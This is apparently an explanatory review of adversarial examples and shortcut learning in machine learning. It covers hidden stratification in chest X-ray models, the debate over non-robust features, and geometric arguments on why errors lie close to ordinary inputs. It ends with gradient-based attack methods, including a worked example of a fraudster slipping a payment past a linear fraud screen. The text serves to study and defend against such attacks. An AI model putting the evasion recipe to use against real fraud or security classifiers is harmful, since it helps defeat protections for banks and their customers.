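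In medicine, a shortcut can do harm without any attacker. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax scans in the test set showed one. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

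The team then scored the model on each group separately, using the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. It was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, whose lives are most at risk.

The single label "pneumothorax" covered two subpopulations, and the overall score mostly reflected performance on the larger one. A model can also do worse on a hidden subgroup without using a shortcut. In the same study, a hip-fracture model found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones.

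Hospitals can compare results across groups only if someone has recorded which group each patient belongs to. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard check, which splits results by recorded attributes, misses groups defined by image properties that clinical records leave out. Grouping scans automatically sometimes helps. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax scans by the model's internal representation, drains appeared in 17% of scans in a cluster with many errors and 84% in a cluster with few. The method found no useful separation on a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays.

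### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Networks can rely on cues that people can see, such as grass and chest drains. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks also rely on cues people cannot see, and that this makes them vulnerable to tiny changes in the input.

They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. For two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1:

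useful: mean[*y* × *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: mean[lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is any change the attacker is allowed to make, and the lowest value is the result of the most damaging one. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose some pixels are one brightness step lighter than average in every picture of a dog and one step darker in every other picture. These pixels predict the label perfectly, but an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing each by two steps out of 255. A floppy ear, which Ilyas gave *Communications of the ACM* as an example of a robust feature, would still look like a dog's ear after such a change. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use the faint pattern as readily as the ear.

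Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. For each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they chose a wrong class as a target. They altered the image very slightly, until an ordinary trained network assigned it to the target class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the whole resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

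The target class was random in one version and depended on the true class in the other, where all dogs might have the target "frog". They repeated both on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
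| Altered towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The second network was trained on no correctly labelled pictures in the usual sense, so most of what it learned about real dogs must have come from the alterations. So the alterations were not meaningless noise that happened to cause errors in the first network, because training on such noise could not have helped the second network classify ordinary photographs.

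The random version's result could have another explanation, because an alteration towards "frog" might add a faint, visibly frog-like trace that the new network could learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed version is better evidence because the visible content of its images consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned only what dogs look like would call every test dog a frog and score close to zero, so the network must have used cues in the alterations to reach 43.7%.

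It is unclear what these cues are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers. The cues do predict the label under *p*, so a larger sample would only confirm them. The attacker creates the exception by producing an input where the cue no longer matches the label.

### Errors that belong to one model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attackers can also find errors that don't correspond to any useful feature. The standard attack alters an image in the direction that most increases the network's score for the target class, and that direction may well include real features of the class. Nakkiran also required the altered image to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starts, still favoured the right answer.

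This attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack. But only 0.8% of its images got the same wrong answer from a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the target class fixed by the true one. After training on the standard attack's images, a new network classified 23.7% of clean photographs correctly. With his own images the figure was 2.5%, while 75.9% of its answers matched the shifted labels. It had learned what dogs look like and that the name for them is "frog". (His 23.7% is the right baseline here, since the size of his alterations differed from Ilyas's.)

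Nakkiran also built a case where the data contain no fragile cue. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves it and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Memorising the wrong labels made it fragile, even though the simple rule has no real exceptions.

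The two results are compatible, because the relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples exploit features that help on ordinary images, and Nakkiran's shows that others do not. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept his examples and say they never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They argue that fixing a model's bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples, because the useful features will remain.

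Nakkiran has a good objection to their definition. For any robust feature, one can write down a fragile function that agrees with it on all natural data, so every dataset has "non-robust features" in the formal sense. This weakens the definition as a description of data but does not undermine the experiment, since a network did learn from the alterations.

Which kind an attacker finds appears to depend on how much the attack can change the image. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers and measured how far each altered image also changed the answers of four identically designed networks trained from different seeds. When the attack could make only very small changes, a sizeable share of the successful images barely affected the other networks. With larger changes, most successful images affected them too, which Crawford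 and colleagues take as a sign that the attack had altered real features.

Errors specific to one model are also easier to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86% of the images built not to transfer returned to their correct label, while images from the standard attack kept the wrong label 95% of the time. An attacker who cannot control exactly how an image reaches the model would therefore do better with the standard attack. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of image lie on a continuum, and their evidence comes from two datasets of small images.

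### Why models share errors

Biggio's group had found that inputs crafted to evade a stand-in model also worked on the real target. He told *Communications of the ACM* that this happens because different classifiers "tend to learn the same correlations from the data". If two models rely on the same cue, an input on which that cue is misleading will fool both. The attacker needs only a model trained on similar data, which is easy to obtain because popular datasets such as ImageNet are public.

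Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs. They trained a network of each design on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and measured how often adversarial examples made for that ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same design. The designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by the transferred examples. Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's examples to the comparison, and these fitted the trend: networks learned almost nothing from them, and they hardly transferred. Half a dozen points are weak evidence for a trend, but Nakkiran's result strengthens it considerably because he designed his examples to contradict the original account.

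In a mathematical model of wide networks, by contrast, D'Amour and colleagues found that an attack may not transfer. Two networks with different random first layers have the same test error, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. Attacks therefore transfer when they exploit the part of a model that the data determine, rather than the part that depends on the random seed.

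Larger systems also share cues. *SpurLens* (2025) searched for misleading cues in five models, from several developers, that answer questions about images. In all five, the cue with the largest effect was magnets for refrigerators and leaves or flowers for vases.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Much of this evidence comes from networks trained on a single labelled dataset. Developers now usually start with broad pretraining on vast collections of web text and images. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that scale would be enough, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support them, at least in showing that shortcuts survive, even though one might expect such varied data to include plenty of cows on beaches.

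In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as taking someone walking with ski poles to be skiing. For each error, the team generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

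They then tested 15 models. OpenAI's o3, among the newest, answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly, 50.0% of those about generated images with the cue, and 29.0% of those about the 124 original images. All 15 models did worse on the originals than random guessing, which would have scored 40.7%. Difficulty alone would only push accuracy down towards the guessing rate, so scores below it suggest that the models tended to choose the same wrong answers, even though they came from different companies and the team had started from the errors of only one.

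Language models behave similarly. *Natural language inference* tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and in older benchmarks a negation such as "not" in the second sentence often reveals the answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models on 368 newly written items, some in the style of such a benchmark and some without these cues. All eight showed the same shortcut pattern. Since the items were new, the models could not have memorised the answers.

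When words conflict with other cues, models often seem to follow the words. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) assembled 620 video clips in which the words suggest the opposite of the speaker's real attitude, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Every general-purpose multimodal model tested without further training did far worse than chance. These results are a poor guide to performance in ordinary conversation, where words and tone mostly agree, but someone who wants to mislead such a model can use sarcasm deliberately.

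High scores on ordinary benchmarks are not good evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on some of the questions from two visual benchmarks and tested it on the rest. Without seeing any images, the model scored 17.9 points higher on one benchmark and 13.1 points higher on the other than it had before this training.

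It is less clear whether broader training data has made shortcuts less common. The BiT models in the table were first trained on about 300 million images, and they did far better than the ResNets on every stress test. But BiT is also a larger network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of size. Its results still varied with the seed, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNets' did. The newer tests don't settle the question either, because they use cases selected because a cue misleads, and none varies the breadth of the training data while keeping the model the same.

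SpuriVerse gives a rough lower limit on the share of GPT-4o's errors that come from spurious cues. Its 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of the model's errors, though the screening must have discarded many others. Even a small share would be enough for an attacker who knows one of the cues.

Targeted training had a clearer effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the shortcuts and tested it on others it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. They infer that the model had depended on shortcuts for part of its ordinary accuracy. It may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since that answer was wrong throughout its new training data.

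## Why rare errors can lie close to ordinary inputs

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a very small set can be close to almost every point. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, because it has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. An accurate network's errors can therefore be rare and still lie close to most of the pictures it gets right, although experience with two or three dimensions would lead one to expect them to be far away. This may explain why the alterations that Szegedy and his colleagues found could be almost invisible.

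### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so the boundary between its two answers is flat. Suppose the classifier gets an image right, and the nearest point of the boundary is a distance *d* away, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixel values. Random noise then shifts each value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. If the noise does not change the right answer, the classifier gets wrong any noisy copy that lands beyond the boundary.

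Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. In any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate in noise, μ, is therefore the probability that a normal variable with standard deviation σ exceeds *d*, which gives:

*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

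Ford and colleagues apply the formula to noise with σ = 0.1, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, its nearest error must be 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is more than 20 times farther away, because the noise changes every value in the image. Its distance is about σ√*m* in *m* dimensions, or 5.54 when *m* is 3,072. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.23 alters each value by about one brightness step out of 255.

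The gap between typical noise and the nearest error is small when an input has few values. For the 15 marks in Duin's student records, typical noise would lie at 3.9σ and the nearest error at 2.3σ, so looking at noisy records would also give a fair idea of how far away the errors were.

Making the classifier more accurate moves the errors away very slowly. With the same noise, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.31 when the error rate is 1 in 1,000, and 0.48 when it is 1 in a million.

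### How closely image networks followed the formula

A neural network's boundary can curve, so the flat-boundary formula may not apply. In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a standard method, and compared its distance from the image with the 2.33σ that a flat boundary would give.

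Most test images fell close to the predicted line. The network that deviated most had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images with their correct labels), and its errors were farther from the original images than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues conclude that errors so close to the original images are unsurprising given how often these networks failed in noise, and that strange folds in the boundary aren't needed to explain them.

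The agreement is looser for single images. When Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the copies as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.25, and a search found one at 0.19. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur. A prediction based on one kind of error can therefore overestimate the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about ten.

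These comparisons describe particular networks. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for every model, but it bounds distances from the noisy copies instead of the original image. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as the inequality allows. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so moving the errors appreciably farther from noisy images would have required lowering the error rate.

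It is hard to learn to classify new noisy images accurately from a finite sample. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the original image, a single point at the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, is itself close to an error. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST digits made one network, whose decision boundary was far from flat, resistant to small changes in clean images but no more accurate on noisy ones.

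### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Noisy photographs are not quite ordinary inputs, and nobody knows the true distribution of clean ones. *Adversarial Spheres* therefore used an invented task whose data distribution was known exactly. The data are points in 500 dimensions, half spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The model has to tell which sphere a point is on. A perfect rule would answer "outer" whenever the point is more than 1.15 from the centre. The labels contain no mistakes, the classes do not overlap, and there are no exceptions to learn.

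The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, using each point only once. They then tested it on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, and it made no errors.

The researchers could still find errors by searching. Their attack starts from a random point, takes a small step that raises the network's score for the wrong sphere, rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, and repeats. Rescaling keeps every point on its original sphere, so each is a valid input with the same correct answer, and random sampling is as likely to produce it as any other point on that sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart. When the researchers let the search move off the inner sphere into the empty gap between the two spheres, the average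 distance fell to 0.08.

In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors after training on only 100 points. The attack found no errors in up to about 60 dimensions, though it may have missed some. The average distance to the nearest error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and at 0.18 in 500.

### Why the errors cannot be far away

The team also proved a limit that applies to any model on this task. Let μ(*E*) be the share of the inner sphere that the model gets wrong, and *d*(*E*) the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. By an older result in geometry, the arrangement of errors that makes this average as large as possible is a cap, which consists of all the points beyond a certain height along one axis. In *m* dimensions, the height of a random point along any chosen axis is approximately normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation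 of 1/√*m*. The greatest possible average distance is therefore roughly:

*d*(*E*) ≈ −Φ⁻¹(μ(*E*)) / √*m*

In 500 dimensions, 1/√*m* is 0.045, so a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. About 98% of the surface lies within 0.10 of the equator, and the cap begins at the edge of that band. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface would sit near the north pole, far from most of the surface.

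Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million makes errors 100,000 times rarer, but raises the maximum average distance to the nearest error only from about 0.10 to 0.23. Doubling that maximum again would require an error rate of around 1 in 10²⁵.

The network that made no errors in 20 million tests had errors closer to ordinary inputs than this limit requires. With an error rate below 1 in 10 million, its nearest errors could have been 0.23 away or more, but the attack found them at 0.18. Earlier in training, when networks still made enough errors for the team to measure the rate, three very different designs stayed close to the limit. The largest had eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters.

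The theorem depends only on the size of the error set, so it applies whether the errors come from real exceptions or from the fit. It also implies that a defender on this task cannot identify an attack from the input alone, because most errors, including those that occur by chance, lie near correctly classified points.

### How a finite sample spoils a perfect rule

It is difficult to say exactly what the two-layer network had learned. The team therefore trained a simpler one, which squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, its rule is to answer "outer" whenever:

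α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² > 1

The *z* values are the coordinates of the point, and the α values are coefficients that the network learns. The rule classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients are between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. If a coefficient is above 1, the rule will classify a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along that coefficient's direction as outer. If a coefficient is below 0.59, it will classify a point on the outer sphere along that direction as inner.

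When every training point was new, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range, so the network was perfect and no attack could succeed. The team then trained it again on a fixed set of one million points. It again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were now wrong. Versions of the paper differ on how many, giving either 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, or 394 and about 10⁻¹¹. A caption links the higher error rate to a run on only 100,000 points, so the first pair of figures probably belongs to the million-point run. Both error rates are extrapolations into the far tail of a normal distribution, and the team did not know how accurate they were.

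A rule with wrong coefficients can still classify random points correctly because a random point's length is spread over all 500 directions. Coefficients that are too high then offset those that are too low, and the sum is close to the average coefficient multiplied by the squared radius. With an average of 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, which are on the correct sides of 1. An attacker upsets this balance by moving a point on the inner sphere towards the directions whose coefficients are too high. Random points practically never have so much of their length in those directions, so neither the sample nor the test contains a case that would expose the error.

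Fitting a finite sample can destroy a rule that was already perfect. The team started the network with all its coefficients in the right range and continued training it on the finite sample. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find errors again. The average loss on test points fell because training rewards confidence in the right answer, and the network became more confident about typical points. However, its worst-case loss rose sharply.

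The same cancellation occurs in a network that is too small. In 2,000 dimensions, a perfect rule needs at least 2,000 hidden units, but the team trained a network with 1,000. It responded to at most half of the directions, so it would misclassify as inner any point on the outer sphere that lay entirely in the remaining directions. Even so, its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

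The task has no exceptions, so these errors all come from the fit. More data removed them from the quadratic network but not from the two-layer one, which had also seen 50 million points. The quadratic network could express little besides ellipsoids, which include spheres, so the data had far fewer wrong rules to exclude.

### Real images are not spread like a sphere

The proof depends on a sphere looking the same in every direction. Images vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. *Adversarial Spheres* tests the effect of this difference on MNIST digits. It defines an artificial error set as everything beyond a certain point along the direction in which the digits vary most, with the point chosen so that the set covers 1% of the images. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a similar error rate of 0.7%,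 but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3.

So it is impossible to prove that every 1% error set lies close to most digits. The ordinary network's errors were much closer to the digits than its error rate required, so they could be moved farther away without reducing their number. An adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4% had reached a distance of about 5.0, though a better attack might have found closer errors.

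Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested a more general theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. It covers images with values from 0 to 1 and any classifier that gives a class less than half of the space of possible images. If no part of the class has a probability density above *U*, a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an image with a different answer, with a probability of at least:

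1 − *U* × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the class were spread evenly over all possible images, *U* would be 1, and at least 99.3% of its members would be within a distance of 1. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so at higher resolution the same total change is divided among more pixels. A distance of 1 is about 4.6 brightness steps per value in a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a step in a 400 × 400 colour image.

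Real classes are far more concentrated than this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied three datasets, containing images of vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten AI image generators. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held all its images. They wrote this volume as e^(−λ*m*), where *m* is the number of values per image. The volume would shrink exponentially as resolution rose even if λ stayed the same, but λ also increased. For the average class of seeds, it went from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The density inside such a small box must be so high that, at 96 × 96 pixels, the theorem would guarantee nothing about the average class of seeds until ε reached about 160. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 166.

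Their estimate required more images per class than the datasets contain, so they produced at least 30,000 for each class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. These images only roughly approximate a real sample, but the theorem fails by such a wide margin that a better sample would be unlikely to change that conclusion.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 image classifiers, covering four designs, four resolutions and four kinds of training or defence, and measured the smallest change that fooled each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change became systematically smaller as the resolution rose. However, they measured it as the average squared change per value, and an error at the same total distance needs less change per value when an image has more values. The result therefore matters more for whether a person would notice the attack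 than for where the errors are.

Attackers who wanted a particular wrong answer needed only slightly larger changes than attackers who would accept any wrong answer, and this difference also shrank as resolution rose. Images therefore seem to lie close to the regions of most classes, not just one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is caused by the way images fill the space or by the design of the networks. Tightly confined classes could in principle allow a robust classifier if they are also far enough apart, but the researchers could not check whether they are.

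### Valid inputs and the empty space around them

The attack on the spheres found errors among valid cases, but most of the errors that Kindermans and Staats found in 2022 were not valid cases. They studied the task of deciding whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program generated each curve from a list of numbers and worked out the right answer, so they could produce as many correctly labelled 60 × 60 pixel images as they liked.

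Accuracy rose with the amount of training data, from 89.35% for a network trained on about 33,000 images to 97.95% for one trained on about 2 million and 98.75% for one trained on 66 million. Of the curves that this last network still got wrong, 53% were so close to the true boundary that a tiny change to the curve would change the right answer, compared with 6% of all curves. Kindermans and Staats then attacked the same network in two ways. The first attack made a very hard-to-see change to the pixels, with a total size of 0.15, and reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The second changed the numbers from which the program draws the curve, so every attacked image was still a valid drawing, and the program recalculated the right answer after each change. The most effective of the nine sizes they tried for this attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger changes did less damage, partly because they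 often turned a difficult curve into an easy one.

Data sparsity may explain the difference between the two attacks. A training sample contains only valid cases, so the network's answers for inputs just beside them are whatever the fitting happens to produce. To test this, Kindermans and Staats filled part of that surrounding space by training another network on drawings with random noise added to the pixels. The pixel attack of size 0.15 now left accuracy at 92.84%. About 92% of the successful attacks had therefore depended on the lack of training data around the drawings.

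Noise training protected the network less fully on larger images. Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 × 120 pixels, so an attack needed a size of 0.30 to change each pixel by the same amount. The noise-trained network was more accurate than before on unattacked images, but its accuracy under that attack was 88.52%. They do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely, because the space around the data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also point out that noise training had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are far smaller than their dataset and contain ambiguous pictures.

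The difference between the two tasks probably comes from how much of the space the valid cases occupy. The surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 dimensions, so an attacker can move in almost any direction and remain among valid cases. Drawings of curves occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and almost any change to the pixels produces an image outside that part. Even in the sphere task, letting the attacker leave the surface more than halved the distance to the nearest error.

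Photographs are presumably more like the drawings, but nobody has a program that generates all valid photographs and labels them correctly. Different lenses and compression methods leave different traces in the pixels, so it is unclear whether a slightly altered photograph is still valid. The answer matters for security only if the attacker has to use valid inputs. A fraudster has to submit a payment that the bank's system accepts, but someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel freely.

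### Perceptual manifolds

The training data leave most of the space empty, but a network can still classify images there. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats and any other images that the network confidently classifies as cats.

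To sample from this set, they start with an image of pure random noise and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping when it passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the resulting images spread over, using two measures. The participation ratio is computed from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along their main directions:

participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

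One measure equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and the full number of dimensions if the variation is the same in all of them. The other compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound unless the sample is enormous.

| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
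| Images that a standard network confidently assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The standard network's images vary in nearly all of the space's 3,072 dimensions and look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the gap by comparing 3,060 dimensions with about 20, but those figures come from different measures. The comparison is 3,060 with 10 on one measure and at least 500 with 20 on the other.

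Broader training does not remove the gap. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model, learned to match pictures with descriptions from a large collection of web images. The images it matched to descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters gave much the same result as the real descriptions.

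Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of images the model classifies as cats extends through nearly the whole space, a photograph of a dog will almost certainly be close to it. In the spheres example, the errors were a tiny set of valid inputs that the geometry placed close to all the others. Here the error set can be vast, but it adds almost nothing to the test error because ordinary photographs never fall into most of it.

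Robust accuracy here is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. They predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and that those manifolds would be farther from a random starting image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. When the search started from noise, one of the most robust networks, with a robust accuracy of 71%, produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% produced only noise, and its ratios were still between about 1,400 and 3,000.

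The two predictions are not fully independent, because the method itself tends to produce a high dimension when the distance is short. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If the network becomes confident after a very small change, the finished image is still mostly the original noise, so the participation ratio is bound to be high. The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause. None of these networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension, and whatever made them robust may have reduced it as a side effect.

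A set can also have a high dimension and still be small, just as a marble has as many dimensions as the room it lies in. Salvatore and colleagues relate dimension to distance with a simplified model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid of roughly the estimated volume. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, whereas an attacker who may change every value by 8 brightness steps can move an image by at most 1.7. The model therefore reproduces the trend but not the closeness of real adversarial examples. There is better evidence for the simpler claim that ordinary networks confidently label huge numbers of images in which people recognize nothing.

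### Fragility before any training

Some of the fragility may come from the networks themselves. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a result about convolutional networks with two possible answers and random weights, as they are before training starts. For a typical input *x* with *m* values and a length of ‖*x*‖, a change of size

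constant × ‖*x*‖ / √*m*

is enough to reverse the answer with a probability of at least 95%, and a single step along the gradient finds it. Leaving the constant aside, this is about 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% of the length of an image with 150,528 values.

The factor 1/√*m* arises for the same reason as on the spheres. A fixed input has only about 1/√*m* of its length in a randomly chosen direction, so a network that classifies inputs by a random direction puts almost every input close to its boundary. Most of the proof shows that this remains true with several convolutional layers. Daniely and Mehalel show that the network's output is usually moderate in size, that its gradient is not too small, and that the gradient barely changes within a short distance. A short move against the gradient therefore takes the output past zero.

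The proof assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers and that their width does not grow too quickly. It also assumes that the activation function, which the network applies to each unit's output, is smooth. This excludes the common ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it.

The theorem concerns reversed answers rather than errors, because an untrained network has not yet learned which answers are right. It does not cover networks whose weights have been changed by training. It does mean that a convolutional network is sensitive to tiny changes before it has seen any data. If training corrects this only in the directions in which the training images vary, the sensitivity would remain in all the others, which would fit what Kindermans and Staats found around their drawings. Training can also introduce errors,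 as it did in the quadratic network on the spheres, which began with a perfect rule and lost it.

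## How attackers find the errors

Errors can lie close to almost every image but be hard to hit by accident, because only a small share of directions lead to one within a short distance. An attacker therefore needs information about which direction to try. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranks attackers by the information they have. The strongest has the whole network and its training data. Weaker attackers have only the network, only similar data, or only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. The weakest has only a list of past inputs and outputs and cannot submit new ones.

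### Following the gradient

Training a network and attacking it use the same calculation. A network's loss is a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. During training, an algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker who has the network leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value, and adjusts the input to raise it. The list of these responses is the gradient. The attacker is looking for the change δ that solves:

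maximise L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for the input, *y* for its correct label, and ε for the most that any single input value may change.

The cheapest method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

*x′* = *x* + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)

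Every input value moves by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it does not.

We can follow the step by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose a fraud screen scales four facts about a payment to values from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight, and flags the payment if the sum is above zero. A fraudster can change each value by 0.1.

| Input | Weight | Original value | Change | New value |
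|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Age of account | −3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| Distance from home | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Past purchases from this shop | −2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score | | 0.5 (flagged) | −0.8 | −0.3 (passed) |

Because the payment is fraudulent, raising the loss means lowering the score, so the fraudster decreases the values with positive weights and increases those with negative weights. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is the most that any change within the limit can lower it. If the fraudster chose the four directions by tossing a coin, only 2 of the 16 possible combinations would get the payment through.

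The calculated change's advantage over a random one grows with the number of inputs. With 400 inputs and the same mix of weights, the calculated change would lower the score by 80, whereas changes chosen by coin toss would typically shift it by about 4. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the method on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits.

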